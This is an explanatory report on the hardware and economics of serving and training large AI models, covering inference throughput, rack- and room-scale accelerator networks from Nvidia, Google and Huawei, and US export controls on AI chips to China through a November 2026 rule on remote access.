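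Arithmetic becomes the limit only at much larger batch sizes. A 950DT needs about 125 tokens per expert in each round to keep its arithmetic units busy. A single 8,000-token prompt provides that many in prefill, but decode needs about 8,000 users. A B300, which has five times the 8-bit speed and twice the bandwidth, would need about 20,000 users. Memory usually runs out first, since 8,000 users would have only 16 megabytes each in the 128 gigabytes left for caches. The chips also have to read each user's cache separately, so a larger batch doesn't reduce that part of the work.

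Operators have to choose between fast answers and cheap ones. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

If the same chips handle both stages, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Operators therefore often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and send the cache from one to the other, which lets them size each group to suit the workload. In SemiAnalysis' May 2026 tests of V4-Pro on a GB300 rack, which joins 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, the setup with the highest output used 24 chips for prefill and 8 for decode. The setup with the fastest answers used 4 for prefill and 68 for decode.

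Prefill and decode can also run on different kinds of chips. Prefill doesn't need fast memory, which is why Huawei can sell the 950PR for it. Nvidia announced its own prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes the chip as heavily favouring arithmetic over memory bandwidth.

For decode, operators spread the experts over many chips, which is called wide expert parallelism. Suppose 1,024 people are using the model on 48 chips with 144 gigabytes each. Four groups of 12 chips could each hold a full copy and serve 256 people, but each group would then read nearly all the experts in every round. If all 48 chips share a single copy, each chip reads about a quarter as much, and removing the other three copies frees 4.8 terabytes for caches. This adds network traffic, since tokens must travel to their experts and back in every layer.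 SemiAnalysis reports that the best GB300 setups for V4-Pro spread the experts over as many as 32 chips. It also names OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the labs that combine separate prefill with wide expert parallelism in their services.

### Reading less for each token

Quantisation, or storing numbers in fewer bits, helps most during decode. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halves the weight data read in each round. In tests with the open-source serving program vLLM (2026), this switch doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's output on GB300 chips, but the gain was only 14% in a test of prefill alone.

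Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, can use fewer bits per parameter. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a format that replaces each parameter with a 3-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 parameters. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this would cut storage from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, and the number of chips needed to hold the model from six to four. Whether the model stays as accurate depends on how well engineers fit the tables to its parameters.

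Sparse attention mostly helps prefill. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from a laboratory at China Telecom, reports simulations of a 285-billion-parameter model on 32 Ascend 910Cs with texts of 256,000 tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention raised prefill throughput 2.67-fold but decode throughput by only 18%. When several layers shared one selection of earlier tokens to attend to, the gains rose to 4.68-fold and 27%. Decode gained little because the baseline model already had a compressed cache, and sparse attention reduced reading from it by only 15 to 20%. Real deployments may gain less than the simulations, according to the paper.

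Multi-token prediction uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. A small extra component guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one round. It keeps the guesses before the first mistake, so one round can yield several tokens. But when an MoE model serves a single user, checking the guesses means reading more experts. In the example model, checking two guesses raises the reading per round from 48 to about 95 gigabytes, so the reading per token falls only if both are right. In a batch of a few hundred users, the chips are already reading nearly all the experts, so checking guesses adds little reading. In very large batches, checking guesses takes arithmetic capacity away from other users' tokens, and Shan and colleagues found that multi-token prediction then tends to lower output.

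### Recent measurements on Nvidia systems

InferenceX's throughput figures include prompt tokens as well as generated ones. With 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out, only about one in nine of the tokens counted is part of an answer. Counted this way, the GB300 rack in SemiAnalysis' May tests processed 11,056 tokens per second per chip when each user received 13 per second. Throughput fell to 1,920 per chip when each user received 37 per second, and to 139 when each received 73.

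The same tests show how much memory capacity can matter. The chips in a GB200 rack have the same memory bandwidth, links and 8-bit speed as those in a GB300 rack, but only two thirds of the memory and 4-bit speed. At maximum output, the GB300 rack was 1.24 times as fast per chip. At 27 tokens per second for each user, it was 2.83 times as fast (6,182 tokens per second per chip against 2,189). SemiAnalysis attributes this to the extra memory, which let the GB300 rack run larger batches in an arrangement that did not fit on the GB200 rack. Some of the gap may come from less thorough tuning of the GB200 rack, since both figures are interpolated between a few tested setups.

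Software alone has made as large a difference as a new generation of chips. Developers of the serving program SGLang report on the PyTorch blog that V4-Pro's output on GB300 racks rose from about 2,200 tokens per second per chip in April 2026, when the model was released, to about 11,200 by June, at about 50 tokens per second for each user. Only the June figure includes multi-token prediction. Without it, the gain was 2.1-fold at 40 tokens per second for each user.

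The developers spread the experts more widely, merged small programs into larger ones and tracked cache memory more exactly, which allowed larger batches. They began using 4-bit numbers for the intermediate results as well as the experts. In one run, a bug fix raised the share of guesses that the model accepted from 57% to 70%.

The gain on AMD's MI355X, a rival to Nvidia's chips, was more than a hundredfold in about a month, according to Shan and colleagues, because the first version had barely worked. So a benchmark from a model's first weeks on any chip is a poor guide to what the hardware can do.

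The advantage of a newer chip generation depends on how fast each user needs answers. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, reports that GB300 racks ran the older DeepSeek R1 up to 25 times as fast as the H200, a chip of the H100's generation, at 50 tokens per second per user. The gap is smaller if users can wait. Ibarra and colleagues compared GB300 results with measurements that the cloud company CoreWeave made on a pre-production Rubin rack. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. Nvidia's headline figure of ten times uses GB200 results from 2025 as its baseline.

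### Agents and reinforcement learning

An agent works in many short turns, in which it reads a file or a test result, writes a command and waits for the outcome. In recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses as a benchmark, the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, and the median session had 65 turns. Processing the full input every time would mean about 9 million tokens of prefill per session. Nearly all of the input is the same as in the previous turn, so a server that keeps the cache between turns can skip most of this work. This is why InferenceX figures for agents look so high. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a peak of 97,619 tokens per second per chip, but most of those were cached tokens that the chip didn't have to process again.

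Keeping the caches takes a lot of memory. On one server of B300s, Kimi K3's parameters leave room for about 3.25 million cached tokens. Output stopped rising beyond eight simultaneous sessions because the server kept discarding caches that it soon needed again. It found less than 10% of the repeated text in its cache, when 95% was possible. Operators can move idle caches to ordinary server memory or to disks, which are larger but slower. The links between chips also affect output. At 90 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis measured 88,840 tokens per second per chip on GB300 racks and 21,708 on B300 servers, which use nearly the same chips but link them in groups of eight.

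Reinforcement learning brings the same demands into training, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. At the June rate on GB300 racks, V4-Pro wrote about 1,240 tokens per second per chip, so a trillion tokens would take about 9,300 chip-days, compared with about 47,000 at the April rate. Work on serving software therefore also reduces the chip time needed for training. Tarre (2026) reports in *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* that Cognition, which makes a coding agent, uses Nvidia's serving software Dynamo to expand its reinforcement learning.

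Speed for each user matters here as well. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens per task needs about half an hour at 50 tokens per second and more than two hours at 13, not counting the time its tools take. If the laboratory waits for the slowest task before each update, most of its chips sit idle. China Telecom's engineers avoid this by running generation and learning on separate groups of chips, and by letting unfinished tasks continue after the model is updated. DeepSeek logs every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer can resume without recomputation. Separating generation from learning also lets a laboratory generate answers on chips that suit decode and keep its fastest processors for learning.

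## Why are accelerators joined into machines the size of a rack or a room?

No single accelerator can hold a trillion-parameter model, so engineers divide the model among many chips, which must exchange data at almost every step of the calculation. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) reports a Huawei simulation in which communication can take more than 40% of training time on 100,000 chips. Manufacturers therefore use their fastest links to join chips into scale-up domains, groups that can work almost as one machine. The useful size of a domain depends on how engineers divide the model.

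### Five ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, groups of chips train separate copies of the model and combine their gradients once per batch. The exchange is large, but slow links are usually good enough because it happens rarely and the chips can start sending gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for the earlier ones.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Only the results of a stage's last layer have to travel to the next stage. The main cost is waiting, because later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and early stages finish first. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into pieces. With p stages and m pieces of equal length, the idle share of the time is:

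(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

Eight stages and 32 pieces give 7 ÷ 39, or 18%.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies by its own part of the parameter tables, and the chips must add up their partial results before they can go on. They usually do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Suppose eight chips share a model with V4-Pro's dimensions and train it on a text of 8,192 tokens. At 7,168 16-bit numbers per token, one set of results takes up 117 megabytes. To add up the eight sets, each chip sends a different eighth of its results to each of the other seven chips, adds up the eighth it is responsible for, and sends that finished eighth to the other seven. Each chip sends about 205 megabytes in the process. The chips do this 244 times over 61 layers, so each sends about 50 gigabytes in total.

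Eight of Nvidia's B300s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would do the arithmetic for this text in about 0.3 seconds. Sending 50 gigabytes takes 0.06 seconds over the links inside an NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and 0.5 seconds over the links outside it. With the outside links, the chips would spend longer communicating than calculating.

Sequence parallelism divides a long text among the chips. Tokens on one chip have to attend to tokens on others, so the chips exchange keys and values in every layer.

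Expert parallelism spreads an MoE model's experts over many chips, so each token must travel to its experts and back in every layer. The destinations are not known in advance, and any chip may need to reach any other. The messages are small, and delay matters more than bandwidth when the model is writing an answer. With 61 layers, each token requires 122 exchanges. These take 0.4 milliseconds in total if each adds 3 microseconds, but 6 milliseconds if each adds 50, which is almost a third of the 20 milliseconds available per token at 50 tokens per second.

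Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, counted the traffic in training one of Huawei's own MoE models, which has two trillion parameters:

| Kind of parallelism | Size of one transfer | Transfers | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 360 MB | 4,992 | 52.9% |
| Sequence | 180 or 360 MB | 6,656 | 44.1% |
| Expert | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 1.5% |
| Data | 712 MB | 64 | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | 192 MB | 26 | 0.1% |

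Tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, so most of this traffic can stay on short, fast links. But the shares depend heavily on how engineers divide the model. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, and its engineers reported that exchanging data between experts on different servers took about as long as the calculation, so they ran the two at the same time.

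The volume of data sent is also a poor guide to how long communication takes. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that, before tuning, communication made up 52% of the recorded running time when V4-Pro was trained on Huawei's 384-chip machines. Pipeline parallelism accounted for 37% of the communication time and expert parallelism for 15%, with tensor and data parallelism making up nearly all the rest. The pipeline share is probably so high because a chip that is ready to receive data has to wait for the previous stage to finish.

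### The main machines

Nvidia puts a few very fast chips in one rack, while Google and Huawei spread a domain over many racks. The bandwidth figures in the table show how fast one chip can send data.

| Machine | Chips | Bandwidth per chip | Network | Cabling | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Non-blocking | Copper | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Non-blocking | Copper | Second half of 2026 |
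| Google TPU v7 pod | 9,216 | about 0.6 TB/s | 3D torus | Copper and optical | Since 2025 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Non-blocking | Copper and optical | Since 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as sold | 1,024 | 1.0 TB/s | Layered | Copper and optical | Since September 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, stated maximum | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Layered | Copper and optical | Planned for late 2026 |

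Copper is cheap and reliable, but at these speeds it works only over a metre or two, roughly the size of a rack. Longer links need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 does not appear to have shipped. The machine at its first public showing in July had 1,024 chips, in 16 compute cabinets of 64 each, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). Huawei gave its speed as 1 exaFLOP/s (a million trillion operations per second) at 8 bits, which is what 1,024 chips provide, while the full version would reach 8 exaFLOP/s.

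*华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that the Ascend 950 machine was in commercial use by September but gives its maximum as 1,024 chips. Huawei's cloud service also uses the 1,024-chip version, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Larger installations connect several machines over a slower network. China Telecom's "10,000-card pool", reported in 中财网's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026), would need about ten of these machines.

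Huawei has also made its next generation of machines smaller than planned. Epoch AI lists a planned Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei launched in September 2026 has at most 4,096. The first chips for it are due in early 2027.

Huawei's older machine, the CloudMatrix 384, is in wide use. Xinhua reports that more than 1,000 Ascend SuperPoDs are in commercial use, most or all of them this model. Other Chinese companies have built domains smaller than Huawei's newer one. 李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*, mentions a 512-chip machine from Baidu and a 128-chip one from Alibaba at the July exhibition.

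### Why 72 and 8,192 are not directly comparable

In a non-blocking network, all the chips can send at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. The usual measure of a network's capacity is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that one half of the machine can send to the other half each second. In a Blackwell NVL72, 36 chips can each send 0.9 terabytes per second to the other 36, for a total of about 32 terabytes per second. A programmer can treat the 72 chips as equally close to one another.

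CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking, with a bisection bandwidth of 192 × 0.4, or 77 terabytes per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei wired it. Twelve racks hold 48 servers, each with eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Four more racks hold 112 switch chips, and every server has a link to each of them. The machine therefore contains 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. Huawei reports that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within a server.

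Each of the 112 outer switch chips has 48 ports, one for each server, so the machine can't have more than 48 servers. A larger non-blocking machine would need switches with more ports or a third layer of switches.

Huawei's Atlas 950 does not connect all pairs of chips at equal speed. Its UB-Mesh design starts with a rack of 64 chips on eight boards of eight. Each chip has direct links to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. With these 14 links, it can reach any chip in the rack in at most two steps, whereas linking it directly to every other chip would take 63. Sixteen racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and a further layer of switches can join eight such groups. Bandwidth per chip falls at each higher level.

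Liao and colleagues estimate that 87% of the cables in such a network are copper and about a metre long, and only 6% are optical. In their evaluation, the design needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network, and training was at most 7% slower. Huawei was testing its own design, using training jobs laid out to suit it.

Google's pod also works best when chips exchange data with their neighbours. Its chips form a 3D torus, in which each chip has links to six others, one in each direction along three axes, and the ends of each axis are joined. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. Google builds the torus from cubes of 64 chips, connected through optical switches that can rearrange the links between cubes. The network needs few switches for its size, but it works less well when every chip must send data to every other, as in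 expert parallelism.

The bandwidths in the table therefore measure different things. An NVL72 chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to any other chip in its rack. The Atlas figure is only the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and congestion may slow data headed to distant chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, so outsiders cannot tell how severe the congestion would be.

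Nvidia's network also slows down outside the rack, where each chip's bandwidth falls ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes per second. Even if only a fifth of an Atlas chip's bandwidth were available between racks, that would be twice what an Nvidia chip has between two NVL72s. The Atlas could then be the better network for work that needs several hundred chips, even though the NVL72 is better for work that fits on 72.

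Chip counts also don't show how fast each chip is. A B300 has five times the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950, so the 1,024-chip Atlas matches the 8-bit speed of only 2.8 NVL72 racks, although it fills 16 compute cabinets. If all its chips are the 950DT version, it has as much memory and memory bandwidth as seven NVL72 racks.

### Why buyers cannot build their own

Each of these networks uses its manufacturer's own technology: NVLink at Nvidia, the Inter-Chip Interconnect at Google and UnifiedBus at Huawei. The circuits that drive the links are part of the accelerator and work only with matching chips and switches. A buyer also needs the cabling, cooling and software that the manufacturer designed for the whole machine. Even Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip rack at first, according to Epoch AI.

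Someone who obtains individual B300 chips can usually connect them only in servers of eight, with ordinary data-centre networking between the servers. In the SemiAnalysis tests with coding agents, chips linked this way produced about a quarter as much output as chips in 72-chip racks.

Open standards could let buyers combine parts from different companies. UALink, which AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others support, published a specification in 2025 for joining up to 1,024 accelerators. Huawei released the specification for UnifiedBus 2.0 the same year, so other Chinese companies can design chips for it. But a standard cannot add fast links to existing chips, because the right circuits have to be built in. Someone also has to make the switches and write the software.

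The Chinese white paper that 陈 describes defines a "supernode" as tightly linked computers with a single system of memory addresses, so that one chip can read another's memory directly. That makes programming easier, but even with a shared protocol, data from a distant rack takes longer to arrive. CloudMatrix 384 also has two separate conventional networks, one for traffic between machines and one for storage and management.

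### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

In *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, 陶 (2026) gives the argument for Huawei's approach, which is that system engineering has to make up the difference if a single chip cannot beat Nvidia's. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does this on paper. It has 5.3 times as many chips as an NVL72 with B300s and, in total, 1.6 times the 16-bit arithmetic, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 2.4 times the memory.

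Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models benefit most from joined accelerators because serving them depends heavily on memory. Huawei's engineers spread the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 over 320 logic dies (two per chip, on 160 chips), with one expert per die in each layer. Each die then reads only one expert's weights per layer, however many users it serves. The messages for each expert are small, so delay matters more than the modest bandwidth of each link.

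It is less clear that such a model needs a domain of hundreds of chips. Zuo and colleagues themselves describe how DeepSeek spread R1's experts over 144 Nvidia H800s in ordinary eight-chip servers, with only 0.05 terabytes per second of bandwidth per chip between servers. DeepSeek hid much of the delay by processing one group of tokens while another was in transit. The best setups in SemiAnalysis' tests of V4-Pro used no more than 32 chips for the experts, well within one NVL72. Larger models or slower chips may need more, but no published test shows that serving today's models benefits from a domain of 8,192 chips.

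A large domain also makes it easier to share chips among many jobs. In a simulation based on real workloads, Huawei's engineers assumed that each task needs about ten chips in the same domain. Over 94% of the chips were in use with domains of 384 chips, compared with less than 91% with domains of 224, because smaller domains leave more leftover chips in groups too small for any task.

The most obvious cost is electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for a Blackwell NVL72. At peak 16-bit speed, this gives:

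CloudMatrix 384: 560 kW ÷ 289 petaFLOP/s ≈ 1.9 picojoules per operation

NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 180 petaFLOP/s ≈ 0.8 picojoules per operation

Huawei's machine therefore uses about 2.4 times as much energy for the same arithmetic. Part of the difference comes from its less advanced transistors, and part from its switches and optical links.

For a single training run, the extra energy costs little. At 30% MFU on both machines, a run of LongCat-2.0's size would use about 18 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix 384s and 7.5 on NVL72s. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is less than $1 million. Renting H100s for the same run at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $19 million. The difference in energy cost would be larger if the CloudMatrix 384s had a lower MFU than the NVL72s.

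China can also supply the power. It generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as the United States. A thousand CloudMatrix 384s running all year would use about 5 terawatt-hours, or 0.05% of China's output. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Patel and Singh cite. Individual sites may still lack a large enough grid connection or liquid cooling. Huawei sells a different machine for existing air-cooled halls, the Atlas 850E, which has at most 96 chips. Inefficient chips are therefore less of a handicap in China than in places where data centres wait years for power, but they still use up each site's capacity sooner.

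Optical parts increase power use and failures. Huawei (2026) states in a press release that connecting the 4,096 chips of the Atlas 960E would normally take 48,000 optical modules, or almost 12 per chip. The machine instead uses 5,500 larger optical engines, which sit a few centimetres from the chips. The company expects this to save more than 550 kilowatts, about 134 watts per chip, and to double the time between faults. The machine is not yet in service, but these figures give an idea of how much the older modules add to power use and faults.

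Failures become more frequent as the number of parts grows. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a failure about every 26 minutes:

5 × 8,760 hours ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, faults stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. A laboratory that replaces each strong chip with two or three weaker ones can expect two or three times as many faults if the weaker chips are just as reliable.

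UB-Mesh therefore includes a 65th chip in each rack, which takes over when one of the 64 fails, and it reroutes data around broken links. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend 950 cloud service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a fault within ten minutes. The service went on sale in China on 30 September, so customers have had little time to test the claim. At eight faults a day, ten-minute recoveries would take up 80 minutes, or about 6% of the running time.

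The remaining drawback of a layered machine is the extra software work. On an NVL72, engineers mainly have to keep heavy traffic inside the rack. On a layered machine, they have to match each kind of parallelism to a level of the network, for example by keeping tensor parallelism within a rack and using the most distant links for data parallelism. They must also change the layout when a new model has different dimensions. Google has trained its Gemini models on pods in which a chip's location matters, so a company that designs the chips, network and models together can solve the problem. Huawei's customers mostly design their own models and depend on Huawei for the rest. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that these systems make up for its weaker chips.

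## What do US export controls block, and what foreign computing power still reaches Chinese labs?

American export rules limit Chinese companies' access to foreign accelerators but have never ended it. Before 2026, Chinese buyers legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia data-centre chips, most of them weaker models that Nvidia designed for China. More powerful chips have entered the country in breach of the rules, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad. The United States did little to restrict renting until November 2026.

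When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls in October 2022, it gave mainly military reasons. It argued that China could use advanced chips to design weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and run surveillance systems that violate human rights. The aim has since broadened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, whether for military or civilian use.

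### How the rules score a chip

BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), their peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers it performs 989 trillion operations per second, which gives almost the same score. When a chip's number formats give different scores, the rules use the highest. Nvidia's B300 scores about 40,000 at 8 bits, but its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP to about 54,000.

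A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. BIS uses this measure to cover chips that are too small to reach a high TPP but do a lot of arithmetic for their size.

Since January 2026, BIS has also considered memory bandwidth. It reviews exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. It normally refuses exports of chips above either limit.

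| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Normally refused |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 GB/s | Chinese chip |

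The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit. Even these chips, which BIS is willing to consider, are stronger on paper than the 950DT, Huawei's main chip of 2026. The H200 has twice the 950DT's TPP and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, and the MI325X has 2.6 times the TPP and 1.5 times the bandwidth.

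### The rules up to mid-2026

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the first rule did not prevent large training runs.

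In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links and added one about performance density. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower tier of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. It was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, and Nvidia sold it in China until April 2025.

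In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment. These controls mainly limit what Chinese factories can produce.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have created a worldwide licensing system, with controls on chips and on the parameters of some advanced closed models. Each country in the middle tier could have imported chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s, each of which has a TPP of 15,832. A country could have doubled its allowance by adopting similar controls. The Trump administration announced in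 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

**January 2026.** President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

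- It ships no more than half as many units of the product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States.
- The exports delay no American orders and take no foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples of the chips in the United States before export.

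The new policy applied only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had some chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but would normally be refused them for its own data centre in Malaysia.

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad was still in force. Exporters had asked because the bureau had moved the requirement into the part of the rules that it was no longer enforcing. The requirement dates from November 2023 and applies in every country outside the United States. But the guidance let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had, and it did not stop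 Chinese companies from renting chips that someone else owned.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, noted in May that BIS could already have restricted such rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licences. It thought BIS had probably not done so because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat to national security.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

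That judgement changed within months. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a dispute inside the administration over whether the Commerce Department had acted against Megaspeed too late. Huang returned to his post on 23 November, after the rule had taken effect.

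The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in the middle of the month, and it took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

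Its main provision concerns data centres that give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to such a data centre if those customers have access to more than 12 million of aggregate TPP. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With B300s, the threshold is only about 220 chips, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Facilities that work as a single system over a network count as one data centre.

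At 30% model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), 758 H100s would take about 17 months to complete a pretraining run of LongCat-2.0's size. The threshold is therefore too low for a Chinese laboratory to train a competitive trillion-parameter model in one data centre without a licence. It restricts serving models much less than training them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro can run on eight GB200 chips, so a data centre below the threshold could host dozens of copies for Chinese customers.

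According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers data centres that start serving Chinese customers after their chips arrive, as well as American chips inside foreign-made products, however small their share of the product's value. An exporter is responsible only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Operators that already exceed the threshold have to get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.

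*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Stan describes the rule as applying to data centres anywhere, but Morrison Foerster describes controls on exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, which would not normally apply to chips that stay in the United States. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would extend export controls to remote access more generally.

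The rule also tightens checks on foundries and chip-packaging companies. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted accelerators unless they can show otherwise. BIS has narrowed the ways they can do so when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country that faces licence requirements. This affects Chinese designers that want to use foreign foundries.

The rule could still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS can also grant licences above the threshold. Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping when the rule came out, and the future of the controls may depend partly on trade negotiations between the two countries.

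### Which labs outside China need a licence

**Southeast Asia and Brazil.** The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they regularly report the transactions. A Brazilian or Singaporean laboratory can still rent from an American cloud company's local data centre, but a locally owned cloud company needs a licence to buy the same chips. The licence requirement can delay a project, but it does not ban the purchase.

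Some suppliers have already become more cautious. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank who says at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Such suspensions can affect laboratories that have no Chinese customers.

**The Gulf.** The rule restores an earlier licence requirement for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Their companies can buy advanced accelerators with American approval. A Gulf data centre also needs approval to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

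India is not in any of the country groups the rule covers, and the rule does not list it separately, so Indian-owned laboratories can buy advanced chips without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put India in the capped middle tier, but the US has withdrawn it.

Russia is under an American arms embargo, so its companies face the same presumption of refusal as Chinese ones. They did not gain access to the H200 in January because that change applied only to users in China and Macau. The new limits on renting also cover Russian companies.

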